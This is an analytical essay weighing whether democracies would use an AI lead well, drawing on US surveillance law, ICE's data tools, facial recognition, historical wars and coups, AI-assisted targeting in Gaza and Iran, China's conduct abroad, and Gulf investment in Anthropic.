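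In December 2024, a federal district judge in Brooklyn held in a terrorism case that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for an American's messages without a warrant, but she still let prosecutors keep the evidence.

Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026, after months of argument over a classified FISA court opinion. In April, senators had agreed to a short extension in return for a promise about releasing the opinion (Nextgov/FCW, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). The administration then refused to publish it by May 15, according to a June letter from Wyden, and also missed the legal deadline of September 13 (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026).

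Existing court orders still let agencies continue the surveillance until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met, while Wyden and others held out for major reforms such as a warrant requirement. The government argues that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. That is a good reason to keep watching foreign targets, but a much weaker one to oppose a warrant requirement, which would apply only when agents search the collected data for Americans' information.

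### Buying data without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But companies called data brokers sell location records that they collect through phone apps. In slides for California's privacy agency, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) describe how government agencies use this "data broker loophole" to buy what they would otherwise need a warrant or other legal process to obtain. According to a Brennan Center briefing (2026), brokers have sold the locations of people visiting abortion providers.

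In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported that three DHS agencies had broken federal law by buying and using location data without the required privacy assessments. One was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports immigrants. The finding did not settle whether the agencies also needed warrants. Employees had shared passwords, supervisors had not checked the logs for abuse, and one employee had tracked coworkers.

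ICE ended its purchases in 2023. In 2025 it signed a no-bid contract that included Webloc, a phone-tracking product from the surveillance company Penlink. In March 2026, Wyden and dozens of other members of Congress asked the inspector general to investigate again. DHS had still not adopted the department-wide policy the inspector general recommended in 2023, and ICE had cancelled a briefing about the contract one day before the briefing was due.

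The FBI buys commercial data too. Its director, Kash Patel, told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the purchases had produced "some valuable intelligence", according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026). Wyden took this as confirmation that the bureau buys Americans' location data, but an FBI spokesperson said Patel had not stated that. Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans* notes that Patel's predecessor testified in 2023 that, to his knowledge, the FBI was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising.

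Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the purchases at the hearing. He argued that if anyone can buy the data, the FBI should use it to find child molesters and cartel leaders. He compared it to rubbish left on the kerb, which police may search without a warrant. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that a better comparison would be agents paying a landlord for the key to someone's flat. Laperruque's comparison is more accurate, because most people who lock their phones do not know that an app is selling records of their movements. The FBI's access also puts them at more risk than an advertiser's, because the FBI can arrest them.

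Congressional pressure has had some effect. In June 2026 the federal firearms agency, ATF, cancelled its contract for Webloc after questions from Senator Wyden and a Republican congressman, Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026).

### What AI adds

An agency learns little from a stored record until someone connects it with other records. In the COINTELPRO years, FBI clerks did this with paper files, and the labour limited how many people the bureau could follow closely. AI software can read records in different formats, estimate which ones refer to the same person and rank the results, so adding one more person takes almost no extra work. An agency can combine addresses, benefit claims, photographs and car journeys into a profile of how someone lives, even if other agencies gathered each item for a harmless purpose. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts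 the sharing of records between agencies, but it has wide exceptions, including for law enforcement.

Amodei's example of AI transcribing every public conversation is an extreme case of this. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the issues in the Pentagon's dispute with his company in early 2026. That April, Wyden warned that the government could also use AI to pick out Americans for warrantless searches under Section 702.

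ICE already uses a tool of this kind, ELITE, which Palantir developed. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that ELITE maps possible deportation targets, compiles a dossier on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. The data come from government databases, data brokers and the open internet. They include federal health department records, according to *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Tech Policy Press). ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many immigrants live, so people can come to its attention because of where they live.

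DHS describes ELITE much more modestly, as a tool that produces standardised addresses and should not be the main basis for legally significant decisions. That description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category, which has stricter rules. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues question whether ICE's use of ELITE is legal, but the government has not disclosed the tool's exact data sources, its accuracy or how staff check its results. ICE never published the privacy assessment that the law requires, and it let new hires use the tool before they had passed background checks (Loftus, 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*). By October, ICE was analysing voter data in bulk and planning to move the results into ELITE (Kimery, 2026, *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*).

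Since May 2025, immigration agents have also used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people on the street by comparing their faces and fingerprints with government records. The databases behind it hold more than 1.2 billion face images, which agents have used while detaining American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The news site 404 Media has documented a case in which the app misidentified someone. In one video, an ICE officer told a person that he was adding them to a "nice little database" and that they were now a "domestic terrorist". When members of Congress showed the video to Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, in March 2026, she denied that DHS was creating a database of protesters, according to a letter from Representative Goldman's office (2026).

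DHS has bought many such systems in a short time. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* lists, among others, a $30 million Palantir contract in April 2025 for the ImmigrationOS platform, an ICE contract with the facial-recognition company Clearview AI that September, and an app for state and local police in November. In *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, Sharma (2026) argues that automated enforcement avoids the institutions that should hold it to account. That is a serious problem for premise 2, which depends on those institutions.

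### Facial recognition in Britain

British police use vans with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In August 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won a case against South Wales Police in the Court of Appeal. The judges ruled the force's use of the technology unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras. They also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges did not forbid the technology, and police forces wrote new policies and continued to use it.

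By the time Sania, Ziosi and Barez studied the vans for a paper published in June 2026, 13 police forces were using them. Britain still had no specific law on facial recognition, only what the researchers call a patchwork of recommendations. They cite University of Essex auditors who found that operators had wide discretion and that procedures changed between deployments. The auditors studied London's trials in 2019, before the Bridges ruling, so their findings may not describe current practice.

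### Do democracies and autocracies use AI differently?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the British vans with five other AI systems. It classifies the countries using the V-Dem Institute's worldwide democracy ratings.

| System | Where and for what | Type of state | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading licence plates | Liberal democracy | Expanding |
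| Facial recognition vans | Britain, policing | Electoral democracy | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Liberal democracy | The city dismantled it |
| Lavender | Israeli army in Gaza, identifying targets | Electoral democracy | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, policing in Xinjiang | Closed autocracy | Expanding |
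| Sfera | Moscow metro, paying fares by face | Electoral autocracy | Expanding |

They gathered public information about each system, mostly in July and August 2025, from sources such as procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and news investigations. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, testing and launch to oversight and current state. At each stage they looked for features that could support any of six authoritarian practices: coercing people, weakening accountability, creating safeguards only for show, controlling information, repressing people before they have acted, and excluding particular groups.

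Surveillance systems had been expected to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but their features did not divide cleanly between the two. States of both kinds used data gathered for ordinary administration to police residents, and both had gaps in regulation. Moscow, for example, introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. The systems did not need very advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the cameras were sophisticated, but detentions were based on fairly simple rules.

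Flock Safety, a private American company, is their main example of how surveillance can grow without a central authority. Its cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities and connect to state and national police databases. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the data from their own cameras, though they have no legal or ethical training and weaker oversight than the police. They can share this data informally, so federal agencies can get licence-plate data that state laws would otherwise keep from them.

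This arrangement divides responsibility among the company, its customers and the police who search the network. Officers must log a reason for each search, but many enter one too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Flock itself cannot detect improper searches. Sania and colleagues cite a 404 Media report from 2025 about a Texas officer who searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. A city can remove its own cameras, but nobody can shut down the whole network. The division of power, which is the usual defence of democracy, has in this case made it harder to hold anyone responsible.

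The study is good evidence that democracies can build systems with authoritarian features, but it does not show that they treat people as badly as autocracies do. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later research, so they were bound to find more enabling features than restraining ones. They also counted features without weighing the harm, so a vague entry in an American search log and the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang can both illustrate a missing safeguard. They acknowledge that six systems are too few for general conclusions.

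The only system that officials are known to have dismantled was in a democracy: Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck. The city's developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch citizens. The city had set a test that the system could fail, and published the results. After a series of bias audits, it abandoned SlimmeCheck, citing results that showed the system did worse than the existing process.

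Steven Feldstein, then writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had made a much wider but shallower comparison in 2019. His index covered 176 countries and found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance, including about half of the liberal democracies and 37% of the closed autocracies. Much of that difference may be due to wealth, since most liberal democracies are rich and can afford more technology. Feldstein also did not separate lawful uses from abusive ones. His 2022 update covered 179 countries and added the monitoring of social media. In both versions, democracies and autocracies alike have the technology, so an advocate of premise 2 has to look at how governments use it.

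### How long did correction take?

The defenders are right that democracies have corrected some abuses. COINTELPRO and the bulk collection of phone records ended, and in each case the press was free to publish what it learned. But the FBI had run COINTELPRO for 15 years before the burglary exposed it. The NSA had collected phone records for nearly 12 years before Snowden's leak, and telegrams for about 30 years before Congress found out. The oversight bodies created after the earlier abuses did not prevent later ones. The FISA court, which Congress created after the Church Committee's investigation, approved the bulk collection of phone records for seven years before the public knew about it.

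People also cannot easily challenge surveillance they do not know about. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the journalists, lawyers and human rights groups behind it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, even many of its members did not know that agencies were searching the data for information about Americans, according to Wyden.

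Reforms often changed the rules without ending the practice. GCHQ still intercepts communications in bulk and British police still scan faces, though with more safeguards than before. In the United States, ICE resumed buying location data within two years of stopping and, if press reports are right, the FBI replaced one tool for uncounted searches with another. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2: democracies sometimes violate rights at home and then partly correct themselves, often after many years.

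That delay matters for the AI race because Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and a government could misuse such a lead the entire time before the public found out. AI may also make exposure less likely. Snowden could copy the NSA's files because the agency needed thousands of people to run its systems, and a government that gives more of this work to AI will have fewer employees who could reveal misuse.

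## How have democracies treated people outside their borders?

Premise 3 of the democratic-lead argument is that democracies would act well abroad with the power AI gives them. In Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson objects that Amodei judges the danger countries pose to others by whether they are "authoritarian", which describes how a state governs its own people. Robinson argues that Amodei should instead ask whether they are "aggressive", meaning that they threaten people beyond their borders. Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression. Robinson infers that this repression gives the United States little reason to fear China, and he thinks the United States has a far worse record of attacking others.

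This objection weakens premise 3 even if premise 2 is entirely true, because the elections and courts that protect Americans do little for a family in Baghdad or Tehran. That family's safety depends on whether American voters, judges and officials care what happens to it. Robinson lists many American wars and coups but gives hardly any figures, though their scale matters to the comparison with China.

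### Colonies, coups and the invasion of Iraq

Every British adult could vote on equal terms by 1928, but Britain went on governing hundreds of millions of people who could not vote its government out. During the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya (1952–1960), colonial courts hanged 1,090 people, by the historian David Anderson's count, and officials held tens of thousands in camps without trial. Democratic debate did help the detainees, but only after seven years. In 1959, after guards beat 11 detainees to death at Hola camp, members of Parliament protested and the government began closing the camps. In 2013 Britain accepted that its colonial administration had tortured Kenyans, and agreed a settlement of £19.9 million with 5,228 survivors.

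Elected governments have also overthrown foreign governments in secret. In 1951 Iran's parliament nationalised the country's British-owned oil industry, and Mohammad Mosaddegh became prime minister. Britain wanted the oil back, and American officials feared that Iran would fall to communism. In August 1953 the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, paid politicians, newspapers, army officers and street crowds to bring Mosaddegh down. The first attempt failed and Iran's monarch, the Shah, fled the country, but a second succeeded three days later. The Shah then ruled as an autocrat until the revolution of 1979. Mosaddegh had himself weakened Iran's democracy by dissolving parliament through a referendum without a secret ballot, and historians still argue over how much his Iranian opponents contributed to his overthrow. But the CIA stated in a history declassified in 2013 that it directed the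 coup. For most of the 60 years before that, the US government would not admit to the operation, so American voters could not properly judge it.

Iran was one of many cases. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, compared with 6 open ones.

Four democracies, the United States, Britain, Australia and Poland, openly invaded Iraq in 2003 without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Their main justification was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but American inspectors later found no stockpiles. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, has recorded roughly 187,000 to 211,000 civilian deaths from violence since the invasion. A 2013 household survey by Amy Hagopian and colleagues estimated 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to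 751,000. Both totals include many people killed by insurgents and militias, not only those killed by coalition troops. American voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004, and British voters re-elected Tony Blair in 2005.

### Torture and drone strikes

In December 2014 the US Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its report on the CIA's secret prisons. The agency had held at least 119 people after the attacks of September 11, 2001, including at least 26 who did not meet its own standards for detention. Interrogators used what the CIA called "enhanced" techniques on at least 39. They kept detainees awake for up to 180 hours, shut some in small boxes, and waterboarded at least three, pouring water over their faces while they were bound to make them feel that they were drowning. The committee concluded that these methods did not work and that the CIA had misled the White House,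 Congress and the public about them. The CIA admitted serious failings in running the programme but maintained that detainees had given useful intelligence.

President Obama ended the CIA's interrogation programme in 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited all American interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. American institutions did less for the victims. The CIA had held Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, for about four months because it mistook him for someone else, and American courts dismissed his lawsuit, ruling that a trial would expose state secrets. In 2012 the Justice Department closed its criminal inquiry into the interrogations without charging anyone.

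Estimates of civilian deaths from American drone strikes differ widely. In 2016 the US government reported that it had carried out 473 strikes outside its declared war zones between 2009 and 2015, mostly with drones, and had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit that compiled news reports and other local evidence, put the number for the same years at 380 to 801. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to check in remote areas who was a fighter. Even the bureau's higher figure is small compared with the number of deaths in Iraq. But in 2019 President Trump dropped the requirement for annual official figures, so Americans now have less information about these strikes than in 2016.

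### Israel's target-selection systems in Gaza

AI lets an army find targets much faster, so it matters how carefully people check them. Israel, which the V-Dem Institute rates as an electoral democracy, began bombing Gaza after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in an attack on October 7, 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to armed groups.

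Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, separates what the two sides dispute from what they agree on. According to the officers, Lavender marked 37,000 men as potential targets early in the war. A related system, Gospel, suggested buildings to bomb. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed.

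The IDF, Israel's military, replied that Lavender is just a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It says that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. But the military later told the Associated Press that its analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, and that these tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". Both statements can be true only if the AI finds places or suggests leads without classifying people.

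Both sides therefore agree that software helped Israel produce targets quickly and that a person approved them, but they dispute how much that person checked. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, points out that the air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at any time. He suspects that the IDF is describing the intended process while the officers are describing what happened. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that a lawyer does not need to review every target, that anonymous sources may be biased, and that such tools can reduce harm to civilians. Israel had also vetted some of those targets before the war, so 36 an hour is less alarming than it sounds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the military's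 systems, but that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy.

The role of American technology is better documented. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports, from internal company data, that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI technology almost 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack. The military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which staff could then compare with its own targeting systems. One intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation. The military bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military and that its rules forbade customers from using its products to harm people.

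Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, documented at least 5,139 civilians killed in Gaza in 25 days of October 2023, nearly four times as many as in any month of any other conflict it had followed since 2014. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compares the roughly 8,900 fighters whom the army listed as dead or probably dead in May 2025 with the total death toll at the time, about 53,000. The percentage would be lower if the database left out some of the fighters killed, and Israeli leaders had publicly claimed a total of about 20,000. None of these figures shows how many people would have died without AI, because Israel's choice of bombs and its tolerance for civilian deaths also affected the toll.

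### The 2026 war against Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It suggests targets, identifies the unit best placed to hit each one, and proposes a route and a weapon. An officer can then order the strike from the same screen. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI reduced work that took hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

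Anthropic's model Claude has been part of Maven since late 2024, but accounts differ on what it did in Iran. Klare writes that Maven and Claude together can draw up and rank lists of targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran, but not to draw up target lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role for language models such as Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

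The worst known American error came on the first morning, when at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iran's official toll is 168. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years. In March, officials told several news organisations that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States at fault. President Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, and in June he still said, "I don't think it was us."

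Early accounts blamed people rather than software. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images, and that the base had probably been on an American target list for years. Even an internet search could have revealed the school. In September, American officials gave journalists more detail from the unpublished investigation. According to their account, relayed in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an American analyst had noticed the site's new use by 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main targeting database. Some of Cooper's staff had also relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

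If these officials are right, people rather than AI mistook a school for a base, and some of their colleagues assumed the software would catch the error. The pace of the campaign made that assumption more dangerous. Three people familiar with the military's vetting process told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that older targets may not have had a fresh review, given the speed and scale of the operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to a Pentagon office for protecting civilians had also stopped its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that American forces must not hit.

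Amodei said in June that he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude, but that it had obeyed his company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he cannot know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how Claude was used. A deeper problem for premise 3 is that Anthropic's limits would not have protected the children killed in Minab. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the children lived outside the United States and died in a strike that, under American procedures, a human had to approve. The government can also change supplier. The Pentagon has since recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic, and one of its senior officials said that American forces had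 used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

American institutions have responded to Minab, though slowly. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress demanded answers within two weeks. Amnesty International USA reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee later voted to restrict Hegseth's travel money until he releases the investigation. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published it by late November. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Voters have reacted too. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November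 midterm elections.

### Does the democratic peace support premise 3?

Defenders of a democratic lead can point to the democratic peace, a well-known finding in political science that established democracies almost never fight wars against each other. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. By that standard, Michael Doyle found in 1983 that no two secure liberal states had fought each other in nearly two centuries. There are only a few borderline cases, such as the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan.

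Scholars disagree about why democracies rarely fight each other. One explanation is that voters die in wars and are taxed to fund them, so leaders who need their support avoid wars that would be deadly or expensive. Another is that democracies expect each other to settle disputes by bargaining, as their own politicians do at home. Sceptics reply that there were few democracies before 1945, and that most democracies after 1945 had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. But the pattern has held since the Soviet Union dissolved, with many more democracies in the world, which makes the common-enemy explanation less convincing. Erik Gartzke credits trade and economic development rather than democracy.

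The finding supports part of Amodei's entente strategy. If a coalition of democracies led in AI, its members would probably not go to war with each other. This is slightly less certain than it was, because the Trump administration has threatened to use force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, another democracy.

However, the democratic peace does not cover the people over whom Amodei's coalition would hold military superiority. Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026 were not democracies, and researchers generally find that democracies fight non-democracies about as readily as autocracies do. Doyle himself warned that the liberal principles that keep the peace among democracies can make democracies more hostile and less careful towards everyone else. The finding also leaves out covert action, because a coup seldom reaches the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. In the early 1970s, the United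 States secretly worked to undermine Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, a country with a long democratic tradition.

AI might also weaken the restraint voters place on governments. If governments avoid wars because soldiers die in them, an army of autonomous drones gives them less reason to do so. The Iran war suggests that voters will still punish a government for a long and unsuccessful campaign, but they might not punish it for a quick victory with few losses.

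### China's record abroad

Robinson writes that China has "nothing remotely comparable" to the American record. This is largely fair since the 1980s, at least for wars and coups. But his essay leaves out the Chinese cases altogether, much as critics say Anthropic's *2028* leaves out the American ones.

In 1950 Chinese troops invaded Tibet, which had governed itself for almost 40 years. They crushed an uprising in 1959, and Tibet's leader, the Dalai Lama, fled to India. Beijing considers Tibet part of China, so it does not count this as foreign aggression. China also entered the Korean War in 1950 and fought India in 1962. In February 1979 it sent more than 200,000 soldiers into Vietnam, partly to punish the Vietnamese for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, China's ally in Cambodia. The troops withdrew after about a month, and estimates of the Chinese dead range from about 7,000 to 26,000. China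 has not fought a full-scale war since. However, its navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988, and at least 24 soldiers died in a brawl on the Indian border in 2020.

China has become more forceful at sea as its navy has grown. Since 2013 it has built artificial islands with runways in the South China Sea, where several neighbours have rival claims. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights over most of that sea. China rejected the ruling, and its coastguard still rams Philippine boats and fires water cannon at them. The most dangerous case is Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that China claims as its own. China refuses to rule out taking it by force and has repeatedly rehearsed blockading it since 2022.

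The Chinese government also pursues its critics overseas. Freedom House, an American organisation that studies political rights, counted 608 cases between 2014 and 2020 in which governments physically attacked, detained or deported exiles or members of a diaspora. China was responsible for 214 of them, more than any other state. One victim was Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who sold books about China's leaders. He disappeared from his flat in Thailand in 2015 and later received a ten-year prison sentence in China. Such cases weaken Robinson's sharp distinction between repression at home and aggression abroad, because a government that fears criticism has a reason to silence people wherever they live.

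### Would a dominant China behave the same way?

The United States has been able to send large forces almost anywhere since 1945, and for most of that time China has not. China may therefore have fought fewer wars because it lacked the means to fight more. It became more assertive in the South China Sea once it had the ships, which supports this explanation. American history also supports it, since the young United States mostly fought on its own continent and began to intervene around the world only after it had become rich.

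Weakness cannot fully explain China's restraint. Russia has a much smaller economy than China but has invaded Georgia and Ukraine since 2008. China has the world's second-largest military budget but only one acknowledged naval base overseas, in Djibouti, while the United States has several hundred bases abroad. Some of China's restraint looks like a choice. Its leaders may have decided that trade served them better than war, and they could change their minds if AI made wars easier to win. The political scientist David Kang has argued that China was fairly peaceful towards Korea, Japan and Vietnam when it dominated East Asia before the nineteenth century. But it occupied Vietnam for 20 years in the fifteenth century and conquered much of Central Asia in the eighteenth, and today's Communist government may have little in common with the imperial ones.

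John Mearsheimer, the best-known defender of the view that power makes states aggressive, thinks that great powers seek to dominate their regions whatever their form of government. If he is right, a dominant United States would be dangerous, as would a dominant China. Advocates of a democratic lead would then need another basis for premise 5, such as how each state would treat the people it came to rule.

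The closest precedent for a decisive technological lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States had just dropped two atomic bombs on Japanese cities, and some Westerners urged it to threaten the Soviet Union with war, but it did not attack. This is the best historical evidence that a democracy with a great military advantage can hold back. However, the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not have been sure of winning. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the leader's victory much more certain, so the precedent offers only limited reassurance about an American lead. China has never held a comparable advantage, so its past restraint is an even weaker guide to what it would do with one.

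## Does the democratic camp fund, arm and equip autocracies?

The coalition that Amodei calls an entente of democracies does business with many autocracies. American AI companies accept their money, and elected governments approve sales of weapons, chips and surveillance tools to them. These dealings bear on premise 3, that democracies would use the power of AI well abroad. They also raise the question of whether the side that would hold this power is democratic. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf, is the most useful case because it owns shares in American AI companies and buys large numbers of American chips.

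### An Emirati state fund in Anthropic

The UAE bans political parties and has no free press or open elections, and its political prisoners face torture, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*. Freedom House gives the country 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. The royal family of Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate, controls MGX, a state fund that invests in AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that MGX had helped lead a $30 billion funding round, in which Qatar's state fund also took part. MGX also invested in the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced on May 28, two weeks after publishing *2028*, which does not mention MGX.

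Amodei had explained his reasons to staff in July 2025, in a message that WIRED printed at length in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he argued that a "purely financial" investment would not give authoritarian governments the power they would get from the AI supply chain, where large numbers of chips or the biggest data centres could help them gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies. He worried that investors could still gain "soft power" by hinting at more money later. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to hold firm if investors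 asked for more.

Amodei also expected critics to accuse him of hypocrisy. Anthropic had argued against big data centres in the Gulf because, without a ban, companies would compete to get closer to Gulf governments. The ban never came, and he thought a company could consistently want a rule against something and still do it reluctantly once everyone else does. That is reasonable, since a factory owner can support a pollution limit without closing the factory before the limit becomes law. But every competitor can use the same excuse, including a Chinese laboratory that would prefer a slower race. This is how companies end up doing things that none of them wanted to do, and it gives us less reason to hope that the leader will hold back later.

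The reply that a small investor has no control is fairly strong, and The Intercept itself thinks the Emirati stake is probably small. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic also expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale, so hints of more Gulf money should matter less than they did in 2025, although it has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years. But an investor without votes still profits, so anyone who gives this reply accepts that autocrats may grow rich from an American lead as long as someone else runs the company.

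Another reply is that if Anthropic refused Gulf money, it would fall behind and less careful companies would lead. MGX was already backing OpenAI's Stargate data centre project, so a refusal would not have kept Emirati money out of American AI. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic needed MGX. Dozens of other investors joined the two rounds, and Anthropic did not announce how much MGX invested. Even if the reply is right, it compares companies rather than countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so coming from a democracy is not a reason to prefer one to the other.

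Anthropic has been stricter about Chinese money and customers. In September 2025 it barred companies from using Claude if Chinese firms owned more than half of them, because an authoritarian government could force them to share data. The rule did not cover Emirati companies, although Abu Dhabi's government could also demand their data. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that staff at MGX and at G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, can use Claude. The records do not show what the staff use it for, and Amodei's memo had favoured selling to the region under Anthropic's usage policy.

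### G42 and the chip deals

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on the app's users. The next year Bill Marczak of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the app to G42 and Tahnoun. An engineer who had worked at G42 later told WIRED that AI analysed every voice, video and text chat on ToTok for anything the government found suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept. The engineer is a single unnamed source, but the account describes almost exactly what Amodei fears an American government could do with recorded conversations.

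Some of the UAE's surveillance expertise came from the United States. Reuters reported in 2019 that former NSA employees had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over their work for an Emirati company.

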